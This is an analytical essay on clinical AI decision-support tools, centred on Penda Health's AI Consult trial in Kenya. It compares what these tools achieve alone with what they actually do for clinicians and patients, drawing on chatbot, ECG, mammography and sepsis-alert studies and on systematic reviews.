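Some participants may also have made little effort, because they received £2.25 each and had no illness to worry about. The control group was paid the same, which makes the comparison fairer. But typing a full history into a chatbot probably takes more effort than looking at a web page, so low motivation could have hurt the chatbot groups more.

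*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) avoided both problems. Google researchers offered a chatbot to users of the Fitbit health app, who described their own symptoms and received no payment. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 people completed at least one conversation. The researchers assigned them at random to five versions of the chatbot, all using Google's Gemini. One version let the user lead, as an ordinary chatbot does. The other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. Two of these used the standard questions doctors learn to ask, and two used questions the model chose.

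When the chatbot interviewed users, the correct diagnosis was among its first five suggestions in 77.5% of cases with the standard questions and 72.1% with its own questions, a difference that could be due to chance. Accuracy was on average 27.6% higher with an interview than without one. This increase appears to be relative, which would put the ordinary chatbot at about 59%. So people also leave out important facts when the symptoms are their own, and a chatbot can recover some of them by asking. Breda and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that all the major consumer chatbots still left the user to lead the conversation.

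Their figures have weaknesses. Only 1,228 participants, about 9%, reported a diagnosis from a clinician, and the researchers had no medical records to check it against. Some had received the diagnosis before the conversation, which may have affected how they described their symptoms. The study also had no group without AI and did not measure what people did next. It shows how to get more information into the model, but the larger loss in the Oxford study came after the model had the information.

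The most obvious objection to the Oxford study is that much better models have replaced the three it tested. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models will probably score higher on medical tests but say it is unclear whether users will benefit. Greater medical knowledge could not help users much in naming conditions, because the old models already scored 94.9% on this when given the full scenario. To help with that task, a newer model would have to ask better questions or explain its answer more clearly. The old models had far more room to improve at recommending the level of care, so a more accurate model might help people there even if they used it no more skilfully.

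Tests without users cannot show whether chatbots help the public, partly because the results depend heavily on the answer format. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues point out that this figure came from only four written cases, each in 16 versions. The test also required the chatbot to answer with a single letter and did not allow it to ask questions.

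Six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered the basic versions of the same four cases. They recommended too little urgency in 17% of answers when they had to reply in the original format and in 50% when they could write freely. The format had the opposite effect in a separate asthma case, where Gemini 3.1 Pro was wrong all 25 times when it answered with a letter and right all 25 times when it used its own words.

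On the four emergency cases, all the free answers scored as not urgent enough recommended same-day care, which was scored as less than immediate. In 60% of the free answers, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on something the patient had to check or report. Such advice can be sensible, but it works only if the person does the check and understands the result. The Oxford participants often failed at such tasks.

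Studies are beginning to measure the decisions real patients make. Xi (2026), in 2 Minute Medicine, summarises research by Cotte and colleagues on what patients intended to do, and what care they received, after using an AI symptom checker. The patients became less uncertain and used health services more appropriately. However, a change in a patient's plans does not show that the tool was better than a search engine, and greater certainty helps only if the advice was right.

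In a Boston primary care clinic, 98 patients talked to a Google chatbot up to five days before an appointment. Its suggestions included the eventual diagnosis in more than half of cases, according to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*. Physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one for the safety reasons set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) notes that the study had no comparison group and that Google's parent company paid for it. All the patients already had an appointment, so they did not have to decide from the chatbot's answers whether to see a doctor.

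## AI Consult in Kenyan primary care

AI Consult checks a clinician's notes as she writes them and comments when something seems wrong. She does not have to decide to ask a language model for help and then describe the case to it, as physicians and members of the public did in the earlier studies. Penda Health, a private network of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, uses AI Consult with real patients, and a randomised trial has measured their outcomes.

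Most of Penda's patients see a *clinical officer*, who has three years of medical training and a one-year internship and can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), clinical officer Vyonne Njeri says her team may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to ask.

### From a button to a traffic light

Penda introduced the first version of AI Consult in February 2024. Clinicians pressed a button to get written advice from GPT-4o. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues had physicians review 1,469 visits in which clinicians had pressed the button. The advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of these visits, but in 62% the clinician did not change the notes.

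The reviewers judged some of the advice harmful in 115 visits (7.8%). Clinicians adopted the harmful advice, at least in part, in 58% of those visits, but acted on only 22% of the helpful warnings. A simpler explanation than extreme automation bias is that clinicians could follow much of the harmful advice without changing their plans, whereas the helpful warnings required a change. When the researchers re-examined the most serious cases, they found that the model had mostly endorsed a wrong test or treatment that was already in the notes.

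The second version, from January 2025, runs without the clinician pressing a button. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) explains that whenever the clinician finishes one of five parts of the record (the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines), the record system sends everything written so far to GPT-4o. It also sends instructions that summarise Kenyan guidelines and give examples of minor and serious problems. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, in under three seconds on average.

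Green appears as a tick and means the model found no problem. Yellow appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that she must acknowledge before continuing, but she can still leave her plan unchanged.

Penda took several attempts to get the timing right. It first considered checking the notes only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Early versions also raised too many red alerts about missing details in the patient's history. Penda relaxed the threshold for these alerts so that clinicians wouldn't start ignoring them, as hospital staff had done with sepsis warnings.

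### The 2025 quality-improvement study

Between 30 January and 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to half of its clinicians, chosen at random within each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues, most of whom work for Penda or OpenAI, compared nearly 40,000 visits. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study.

A group of 108 physicians counted errors by reading the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits, without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Of these physicians, 29 were from Kenya. They rated four aspects of each visit from 1 to 5, and a rating of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The table shows the results from 1 March onwards. The error rates are approximate because they are calculated from the reductions the study reports.

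| Visits with an error in | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

Two raters reviewing the same visit agreed about treatment errors only somewhat more often than expected by chance (a kappa of 0.22, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Random disagreement tends to hide a difference between groups, so it cannot explain these results, but a preference for fuller notes could. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it, and a rater who sees only the note may mistake better record-keeping for better care.

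Penda also phoned patients eight days after the visit, but only about 39% answered. Of those, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Patients' answers may be a poor measure of the quality of care. Those who had received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate medicines (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they had got the treatment they wanted.

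Staff reported 12 safety incidents, and Korom and colleagues found none in which the tool's advice had caused harm. Two patients died. One was a young adult with chest pain whose clinician did not have access to the tool. It was still running in the background and had produced several red alerts that nobody saw. The other was an infant with low oxygen levels. The tool recommended oxygen, but the clinician may not have seen the alerts, which did not display reliably in the first weeks.

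### Getting clinicians to respond

During the first month, clinicians with the tool left almost as many red alerts unresolved as clinicians without it would have seen if they had had it. Penda then appointed experienced users in each clinic to coach the others. It also sent each clinician with the tool her rate of unresolved red alerts and her rank among peers.

The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20% in the AI group, but stayed at about 40% in the other group. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% in the first month to 13% afterwards, though chance may account for part of the change. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits in which the first check of any part of the record produced a red alert also fell, from 45% to 35%, which suggests they had learned to avoid some mistakes.

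The 16% and 13% reductions are therefore the combined effect of the software, coaching and personal feedback. The same problem had arisen 40 years earlier with the Leeds program for abdominal pain, and Adams and colleagues had addressed it by giving some doctors feedback without the computer. The Penda study had no such group, so it cannot show how much the coaching would have achieved alone. The two percentages still attracted wide attention, and an opinion article in Devex asked whether people were being honest about how much remained to be done.

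### The randomised trial

Bilal Mateen, chief AI officer at the global health non-profit PATH, planned a trial to follow patients more closely. He told GeekWire beforehand he did not know whether the tool would reduce treatment failures, emergency admissions or deaths. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published in *Nature Medicine* in June. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and advice for developing the tool but had no role in the trial.

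The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with AI Consult (52) or without it (51). Between 22 April and 16 July 2025 they enrolled 9,691 patients and counted each one in the group of the officer who saw them. This time the officers got no extra incentives to use the tool, so the trial is closer to a test of the software alone.

The main outcome was *treatment failure* within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a hospital or emergency department, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14. Two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians then judged each reported event. The patients, research assistants and panel did not know who had used the tool.

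Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which favours the tool. If the tool had no effect, chance would produce an adjusted difference at least this large about one time in eight.

### Why the raw and adjusted figures disagree

The raw figures give an odds ratio of 1.08, meaning results were slightly worse with the tool. The main analysis adjusted only for the patient's clinic and officer, so one or both must account for the change from 1.08 to 0.77.

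The trial randomised officers rather than patients, and the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, because their patients are sicker or return more readily, the group with more patients there will have more failures even if the tool has no effect.

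This example has two clinics and invented numbers:

| Treatment failures | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 60 of 2,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 20 of 2,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 68 of 3,000 (2.3%) | 60 of 3,000 (2.0%) |

Patients with the tool do better at each clinic but worse overall, because two thirds of them attend the clinic where failure is more common. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Comparing patients within each clinic gives an odds ratio of about 0.76, while the combined figures give 1.14.

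Officers can have a similar effect. If one officer sees many patients and has an unusually high number of failures, the raw total includes all of those failures, while the adjusted analysis attributes much of the excess to that officer rather than to the tool.

The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but it is still uncertain. There were only 196 failures among 103 officers, about two each, which is little data for estimating how much officers and clinics differed. The estimates for individual clinics favoured the tool at 14 of the 16, but these are not 14 separate pieces of evidence, because the method used to calculate them pulls each clinic's result towards the average. The researchers also lost touch with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the other. These numbers are small, but they could matter because the groups differed by only eight failures.

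NPR reported "a 23% decrease in treatment failures" that was not statistically significant because such failures were rare. The 23% comes from the adjusted odds ratio of 0.77. Slightly more patients in the AI group had treatment failures, but a listener would naturally conclude that fewer did. The 23% is also only the middle of a range from a 45% reduction in the odds to an 8% increase. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* instead gives only the raw failure rates, 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without it, which make the tool look slightly worse than the better, adjusted analysis suggests.

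### Better notes but similar treatment

The panel also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. With AI Consult, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis, 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan and 1.68 times as high for completeness. Each difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The researchers also checked how officers had handled particular conditions, and here the tool made little difference.

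| | With AI Consult | Without AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a fever who received antibiotics | 76% | 79% |
| Antimalarials given after a negative test or no test | 6 of 30 | 7 of 29 |
| Adults with a new diagnosis of high blood pressure | 4.7% | 5.5% |
| Assessed children with a diagnosis of malnutrition | 38% | 36% |
| Adults classed as at risk of type 2 diabetes | 50% | 54% |

Only the difference in diabetes risk was statistically significant, and it was unfavorable to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the model may have identified some of these people as already having diabetes, which would take them out of the at-risk group. Several of the comparisons are too small to show much, but the one for high blood pressure covers about 5,600 adults. If AI Consult made officers much better at diagnosis in general, that comparison should have shown some sign of it.

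Officers could copy the model's suggestions into the record, which could improve the notes more than the care. Reviewers may give a better rating to a note that includes GPT-4o's reasoning even if the patient gets the same treatment. The university's headline, that the tool "improved clinician decisions", therefore goes further than the evidence, which is that reviewers gave better ratings to the decisions as officers had recorded them.

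The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 91.8% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the officer's response was not justified in 71.6% of cases. Better uptake might have produced a larger effect on patients, just as Penda's coaching seems to have increased the effect on errors.

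Using the model cost an average of $0.04 per patient, not including the cost of building and maintaining the system. Spending on antibiotics was about $0.15 per patient lower with the tool. Officers prescribed antibiotics to feverish patients about as often, so they may have chosen cheaper drugs. The researchers had not planned the spending comparison. Even so, AI Consult is cheap enough that a small benefit would justify using it.

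### A similar tool in Nigeria

A study in Kano, Nigeria, tested directly whether better-rated notes mean better care. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), 21 community health workers examined 660 patients at two clinics. For each patient, the worker wrote a plan, received comments from a language model and then revised it. A physician separately examined and treated the same patient, then rated both plans without knowing which was revised.

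The health workers reported that the tool helped them provide better care in 95% of visits, and they changed their prescriptions in 54%. But the physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans and 63% of the revised ones. The revised plans left out a needed medicine slightly less often but included more tests that the physicians considered useless.

For 59 of the patients, academic physicians who had never met them also rated the plans from the written records.

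| Plans with an error (same 59 patients) | Before the model's comments | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rated by the physician who treated the patient | 93% | 90% |
| Rated by academic physicians from the records | 63% | 48% |

The academic reviewers saw a clear improvement, but the treating physicians saw almost none. The two groups differed mainly over patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the model recommended more care. The academics, who had more training, may have understood the long-term risks better. Or the treating physicians may have known that a patient had come about something else and was unlikely to take a new daily tablet. The 59 patients were not typical, because the researchers picked cases in which the treating physician had rated the original plan very badly or had rated the two plans very differently.

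Laboratory tests provided an objective check. After the model's comments, the health workers dropped 30 malaria tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. They added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infection, and only one of each was positive. The share of patients who would have received the wrong treatment for these three conditions hardly changed.

The workers were also poor at telling good advice from bad. About 53% of the model's suggestions would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, compared with 58% of the suggestions the workers followed, which is little better than picking at random. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the physician's own description of each patient's symptoms, its suggestions about tests improved, but the model still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have taken the plan further from the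 physician's.

The workers in Kano were not treating the patients and would normally have referred 77% of them to a physician, so they might have behaved differently in their usual jobs. But their results are still a good reason not to treat the better-rated notes in Kenya as evidence that patients received better care.

### How much AI Consult helps patients

AI Consult may not help patients at all. The raw failure rates, the unchanged prescribing and the Nigerian results are all consistent with this. But the trial did not establish it, because the confidence interval includes reductions in treatment failures large enough to matter. The trial comes closer to ruling out a very large benefit. The researchers designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, and even the most favourable end of the interval, 0.55, falls just short of that.

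A small benefit is also plausible and would be roughly consistent with the 2025 study. If every treatment failure resulted from a treatment error, and AI Consult prevented 13% of those errors, the failure rate would fall from 2.0% to about 1.7%, or three fewer failures per 1,000 patients. The trial's estimate is five fewer, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Mateen told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 patients to detect a meaningful difference.

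The comparison may also have understated the benefit. Many of Penda's clinicians had used the button version since 2024, and about half had used the new one until four days before the trial began. Some officers in the group without the tool may therefore have already learned from it. They also worked alongside colleagues who had it. In the 2025 survey, one clinician said that notes had improved even among those who did not use AI.

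Agweyu and colleagues suggest another explanation, that care at Penda was already too good for the tool to improve it much. Penda audits its clinicians, and an earlier system of automatic reminders had helped raise its adherence to national guidelines from 40% to over 90%. But the physicians in the 2025 study found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without AI Consult, so there was still much to improve. Treatment failures were rare mainly because most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, as Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's authors, says in the University of Birmingham announcement.

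The tool might help more where care is worse, as we would expect if good existing care were the main obstacle, but the Nigerian study gives little support for this. The health workers' original plans contained many errors, and the physicians who had seen the patients judged that the model's comments removed few of them.

A small, unproven benefit seems the most likely of these possibilities. The trial was also too small to provide much evidence about rare harms, and it provides little evidence about effects that take longer than two weeks to appear. Njeri told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate, and when she listened to his chest she heard a murmur. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. Without the alert she would have sent him home, and if his cold had cleared up within 14 days, the visit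 could have counted as a success on the trial's main measure.

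## Where the benefit was lost and where it was kept

AI Consult gave mostly sound advice in Kenya, but its effect on patients was too small or too uncertain for a trial of 9,691 people to establish. The other cases have a similar gap between how well the tool could perform alone and how much it helped its users and their patients.

| Case | Tool alone | People using the tool | Patients | Compared with |
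|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds program, eight hospitals | 68% of diagnoses correct (92% in Leeds) | First diagnosis correct in 65%, up from 46% | Perforated appendices fell from 24% to 12%; no clear change in deaths | The same hospitals before the program |
| Expert systems | Correct diagnosis listed in 52–71% of hard cases | Listed in 45.4% with Iliad or QMR, up from 39.5% | Not measured | The same people before consulting the program |
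| Older mammography software | Marked 16 of 31 interval cancers and 82% of mammograms without cancer | No clear rise in cancers found | Not measured | Mammograms read without the software |
| Newer mammography software (MASAI) | About half of interval cancers classified correctly in other studies | Sensitivity 80.5% against 73.8%, with 44% fewer readings | Interval cancers no more common; deaths not measured | Two radiologists for every mammogram |
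| Epic sepsis model, first version | Flagged 33% of sepsis cases; 12% of flagged stays had sepsis | Antibiotics after 2.3 hours instead of 3.0 | More days alive and out of hospital in a trial of 598 patients | Patients whose clinicians saw no warning |
| SCREEN sepsis alert | A simple rule using three bedside signs | More lactate tests and fluids | Relative risk of death in hospital 0.85 | Wards where staff could not see the alerts |
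| Physicians with GPT-4, 2024 trial | 92% | 76% against 74% | Not measured | Internet searches and medical references |
| Public with chatbots, Oxford study | Named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases | Below 34.5%, against up to 48% | Not measured | Mostly search engines and the NHS website |
| AI Consult | 92% of reviewed red-alert advice mostly safe and appropriate | Better-rated notes but similar treatment | Treatment failed in 2.2% against 2.0%; adjusted odds ratio 0.77, which could be chance | Clinical officers without the tool |

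The tools that scored highest on their own did not help people most. GPT-4 scored 92% alone but raised physicians' scores by 2 points. The best evidence of fewer deaths comes from an alert based on a calculation simple enough for a nurse to do mentally.

The tools cannot be ranked from this table because each was compared with a different baseline. Doctors in the Leeds study had previously worked without even a structured form, so almost any organised help could have improved their diagnoses. The physicians in the 2024 trial could all search the internet, which left GPT-4 less to add.

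When patients seem to have benefited, the tool usually came with a change in how people worked. The Leeds program came with forms and feedback, the Cleveland sepsis warning also went to a pharmacist, and SCREEN required both a nurse and a doctor to respond. This is only a loose pattern, since Penda also built AI Consult carefully into its clinicians' work, and the benefit there remains unproven.

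### From a right answer to a healthier patient

A tool's correct answer helps a patient only if several things happen. Somebody must consult the tool, and the tool must get the right facts. Its answer must tell the user something new. The user must believe the tool when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong. The resulting decision must change a treatment that matters.

Many tools failed because people did not use them. In Winchester, for example, doctors' use of the Leeds program fell to 10% of patients. A 2022 review by Kouri and colleagues, summarised by Healthcare Economist, put the average uptake of decision support at 34.2%. Only 12.4% of otherwise eligible studies had reported uptake, so for most trials nobody can tell whether a disappointing result came from bad advice or from advice that clinicians never read.

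Automatic prompts seem to help. *Effects of Computerized Clinical Decision Support Systems on Practitioner Performance* (Garg, Adhikari and colleagues, 2005) reviewed 100 controlled trials. Systems that prompted users automatically improved clinicians' performance in 73% of trials, compared with 47% for systems that users had to start. Penda switched AI Consult from a button to automatic checks. But staff don't always respond to prompts. At one American health system, they acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's sepsis alerts.

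Missing facts hurt results most when members of the public used chatbots. In the Oxford study, the models named a relevant condition much less often when people described the symptoms themselves. AI Consult avoids some of this loss by reading the clinician's notes, though it has no information about symptoms she never asked about.

Sepsis alerts often added nothing new, because most of the sepsis patients the Epic model flagged in Michigan had received antibiotics in time anyway.

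A new and correct diagnosis may leave the treatment unchanged, or lead to a treatment that makes little difference. Advice can also affect treatment without changing the diagnosis. *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009) describes an experiment in which 105 residents read the same electrocardiogram (ECG). Some copies included a false computer reading of acute ischaemia, a dangerous shortage of blood to the heart muscle, and others had no computer reading.

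The false reading did not significantly affect how the residents interpreted the ECG. But 30% of those who saw it recommended a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 10% of the others. Perhaps residents who already suspected ischaemia were more willing to act after seeing a computer reading that matched their suspicion. A study that measured only their diagnoses would have missed the harm. The experiment used a single ECG, so the size of the effect could be quite different for other patients.

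### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show how these losses add up. A clinician is right in 75% of cases on her own, and a tool is right in 90%, including 80% of the cases she gets wrong. She consults it in 75% of cases. When it would correct her error, she accepts its answer half the time. When she is right and it is wrong, she accepts its answer one time in five.

Out of 1,000 cases, she is right in 750 and wrong in 250. The tool is right in 200 of those 250. Since it is right in 900 cases overall, it must also be right in 700 of the 750 she gets right and wrong in the other 50. She consults it in three quarters of the cases, so it has 150 chances to correct her and about 38 chances to mislead her. She accepts 75 corrections and makes about 8 new mistakes. That leaves her right in about 818 cases, or 82%.

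The general formula is

assisted accuracy = h + c × [(1 − h) × r × b − w × m]

where

- h is the clinician's accuracy alone (0.75)
- c is the share of cases in which she consults the tool (0.75)
- r is the share of her errors in which the tool is right (0.80)
- b is how often she believes it when it would correct her (0.50)
- w is the share of all cases in which she is right and the tool is wrong (0.05)
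- m is how often it then misleads her (0.20).

This gives 0.75 + 0.75 × (0.25 × 0.80 × 0.50 − 0.05 × 0.20) = 0.8175. The values of r and w must describe the tool's answers based on the facts it receives. If the clinician leaves out a key symptom, r falls and w rises. The formula assumes that she consults the tool equally often on easy and difficult cases. She would do better than 82% if she used it mainly when she was likely to be wrong.

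Changing only how often she believes a correction gives these results:

| Corrections believed | Assisted accuracy |
|---|---|
| 25% | 78.0% |
| 50% | 81.8% |
| 75% | 85.5% |
| 100% | 89.3% |

A perfect tool would raise her accuracy to only 84.4% if she still consulted it in 75% of cases and believed half of its corrections. In this example, raising the share of correct advice she believes from 50% to 75% would therefore improve her accuracy more than removing all of the tool's errors.

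It is hard to get a clinician to believe correct advice more often without changing how she treats wrong advice, because a clinician who trusts the tool more will probably also accept more of its mistakes. If she followed the tool every time she consulted it, she would be right in 86.3% of cases, rather than the 89.3% in the last row.

Friedman's 1999 study provides real values for parts of the formula. When users of Iliad and QMR began a consultation without the correct diagnosis, they found it 20% of the time, compared with 40% (0.80 × 0.50) in the example. When they began with the correct diagnosis, they lost it 15% of the time, compared with just over 1% in the example. The old programs therefore corrected fewer errors and, more importantly, introduced many more.

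Better diagnosis then has to improve the patient's health. The clinician in the example makes about 68 more correct diagnoses per 1,000 patients. If half of these change the treatment, and the new treatment prevents a bad outcome for one in ten of those patients, about 3 patients per 1,000 benefit. If 30 per 1,000 would otherwise have had a bad outcome, a trial would need about 48,000 patients in each group to detect the difference reliably. A tool can therefore make a clinician clearly more accurate while its effect on patients is too small to detect reliably in a trial of ordinary size.

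### Telling good advice from bad

Electrocardiograms (ECGs) are useful for studying how doctors respond to advice because the machines that record them usually print a suggested diagnosis. In *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals*, Novotny, Bond and colleagues had 30 doctors in specialist training, half of them in cardiology, read the same 100 ECGs three times. The doctors read them once without suggestions, once with one suggestion per ECG, and the last time with four to choose from. Half of the single suggestions were deliberately wrong.

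| | Agreed with a correct suggestion | Agreed with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiology trainees | 89.6% | 30.7% |
| Other trainees | 87.5% | 42.3% |

The doctors could tell good suggestions from bad ones to some extent, but still accepted about a third of the bad ones. (The figures for correct suggestions are not the same as b in the formula, because they include many ECGs that the doctors would have read correctly anyway.)

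Doctors read ECGs more accurately with four suggested diagnoses than with none. Novotny and colleagues recommend showing several diagnoses, which may stop a doctor from fixing on one. But the test probably overstates the benefit. The correct diagnosis was always among the four, which made the task a multiple-choice question, and a real list can leave it out. The doctors also saw the four suggestions last, after reading the same ECGs twice.

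Doctors in ordinary practice accept wrong readings about as often. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* examined 988 patients in Swedish primary care whose ECGs the computer had labelled with one of these two abnormal heart rhythms. The label was correct in 91% of cases (the computer's positive predictive value), but doctors left 36 of the 89 errors (40%) uncorrected. Twelve patients then received unnecessary anticoagulants, drugs that prevent clots but can cause serious bleeding.

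Doctors often overrule automated ECG readings. *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* analyzed 159,630 routine ECGs and found that physicians changed about 30% of the automated reports. Those with relatively little experience changed fewer. The study did not measure whether the changes made the reports more accurate.

Experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

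Experiments outside medicine suggest that people judge advice best on tasks they are already good at. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments from medicine and other fields, and discusses one research team's tests of the same kind of AI assistance on two tasks.

| Accuracy | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
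| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

On the birds, people knew enough to take the AI's good suggestions and reject many of its bad ones, so people and the AI together did better than either alone. On the hotel reviews, people alone were barely better than a coin toss and had little basis for overruling the AI, and the combination did worse than the AI alone. Yet the AI improved people's scores more on the reviews, by 14 points compared with 9 on the birds.

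The averages across all the experiments follow the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than people alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

### Losing skill

The formula treats the clinician's own accuracy as fixed, but using a tool may change it. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The AI highlights possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

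The researchers looked only at examinations that doctors performed without the AI. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced the AI and in 22.4% in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

This was a before-and-after comparison, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload may explain some of the fall. Three months is also a short time in which to lose a skill, so the doctors may have remained just as able but searched less carefully once they were used to the AI's help. Either way, patients would be worse off whenever the AI was unavailable.

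Suppose the unaided accuracy of the clinician in the worked example fell from 75% to 69%, while the tool stayed as accurate as before, both overall and on the cases she gets wrong. Her assisted accuracy would then fall from about 82% to 78%, and more than half of the original gain would be lost. She would also be less accurate in the quarter of cases where she did not consult the tool.

Diagnostic tools can also teach clinicians. Doctors in the Leeds trials did at least as well with a computer-based teaching package as with live advice, and Penda's clinicians triggered fewer red alerts as they gained experience with AI Consult. Clinicians seem more likely to learn from feedback that explains a mistake after they have made their own judgment than from a mark that shows them where to look, but the colonoscopy study did not compare the two.

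### Reviews of decision support

Broader reviews also find improvements in clinicians' performance more often than in patients' health, so the pattern is not limited to the seven cases. In the review by Garg and colleagues, 62 of the 97 trials that measured clinicians' performance (64%) found an improvement, compared with 7 of the 52 that measured patient outcomes (13%). Garg and colleagues counted a trial as a success only if at least half of its results showed a statistically significant improvement, which means many small trials could have missed real benefits.

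Diagnostic systems did worse than other kinds. They improved clinicians' performance in 4 of 10 trials, whereas reminders about preventive care such as vaccinations did so in 16 of 21. None of the five diagnostic trials that measured patient outcomes found an improvement. A reminder prompts the doctor to take one simple action they already agree with, so most of the steps are easy. Two of the four successful diagnostic systems assessed possible heart attacks in emergency departments and cut unnecessary admissions by 15%. The Leeds program also seems to have helped most by showing which patients could go home.

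Trials whose authors had developed the software succeeded 74% of the time, compared with 28% for independent trials. Developers may choose better settings and train users more thoroughly, but they may also design or report their trials more favourably.

Fifteen years later, *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) combined 122 trials with 1.2 million patients. Decision support raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points, from a typical 39% to about 45%. In the 30 trials that reported clinical results such as controlled blood pressure, the median improvement was 0.3 percentage points. The review left out specialised diagnostic systems, so it mainly covers reminders and advice about prescriptions and tests.

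Results varied widely, and in a quarter of the trials the systems improved care by at least 10 points. Effects were 4.8 points larger for systems that made doctors give a reason for rejecting the advice. In an editorial on the review, Sarkar called the systems' performance "disappointing". That seems fair for the average improvement of 5.8 points, although a gain of that size could prevent many illnesses if the recommended care were a vaccine.

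Recent AI trials look more successful at first. Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, found positive results in 40 of 54 randomised trials. Systems that recognise patterns in images or signals improved diagnosis fairly consistently. Results for prediction and decision support were mixed and depended on how well the system fitted into clinicians' work. Many of the other successes were chatbots and apps that help patients manage a long-term illness, which is a different task from diagnosis.

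*Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (Ong, Ang and colleagues, 2026) found significant benefits in 22 of 31 randomised trials, but mostly on process measures. An exception was AI systems for interpreting heart images, which reduced serious events such as heart attacks by about a quarter, though the reviewers rated the certainty of all the evidence as low or very low. In the largest trial, with more than 1.5 million patients in Britain, giving primary care practices an AI stethoscope and training in its use had no significant effect on the number of new heart failure diagnoses.

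(A smaller review, *Impact of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems on Diagnostic Accuracy* (2026), reports an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations from five trials. That figure is hard to reconcile with its own breakdown, in which four of the trials average 0.38 and the fifth is very small.)

### Whether the old record applies to language models

One could object that the old systems were too weak and slow for us to learn much about language models from their record, and this is partly right. A consultation with MYCIN could take an hour, while AI Consult responds in seconds without anyone retyping the case. A language model can also request a missing fact, unlike a mammography program. The early steps should therefore be much easier now.

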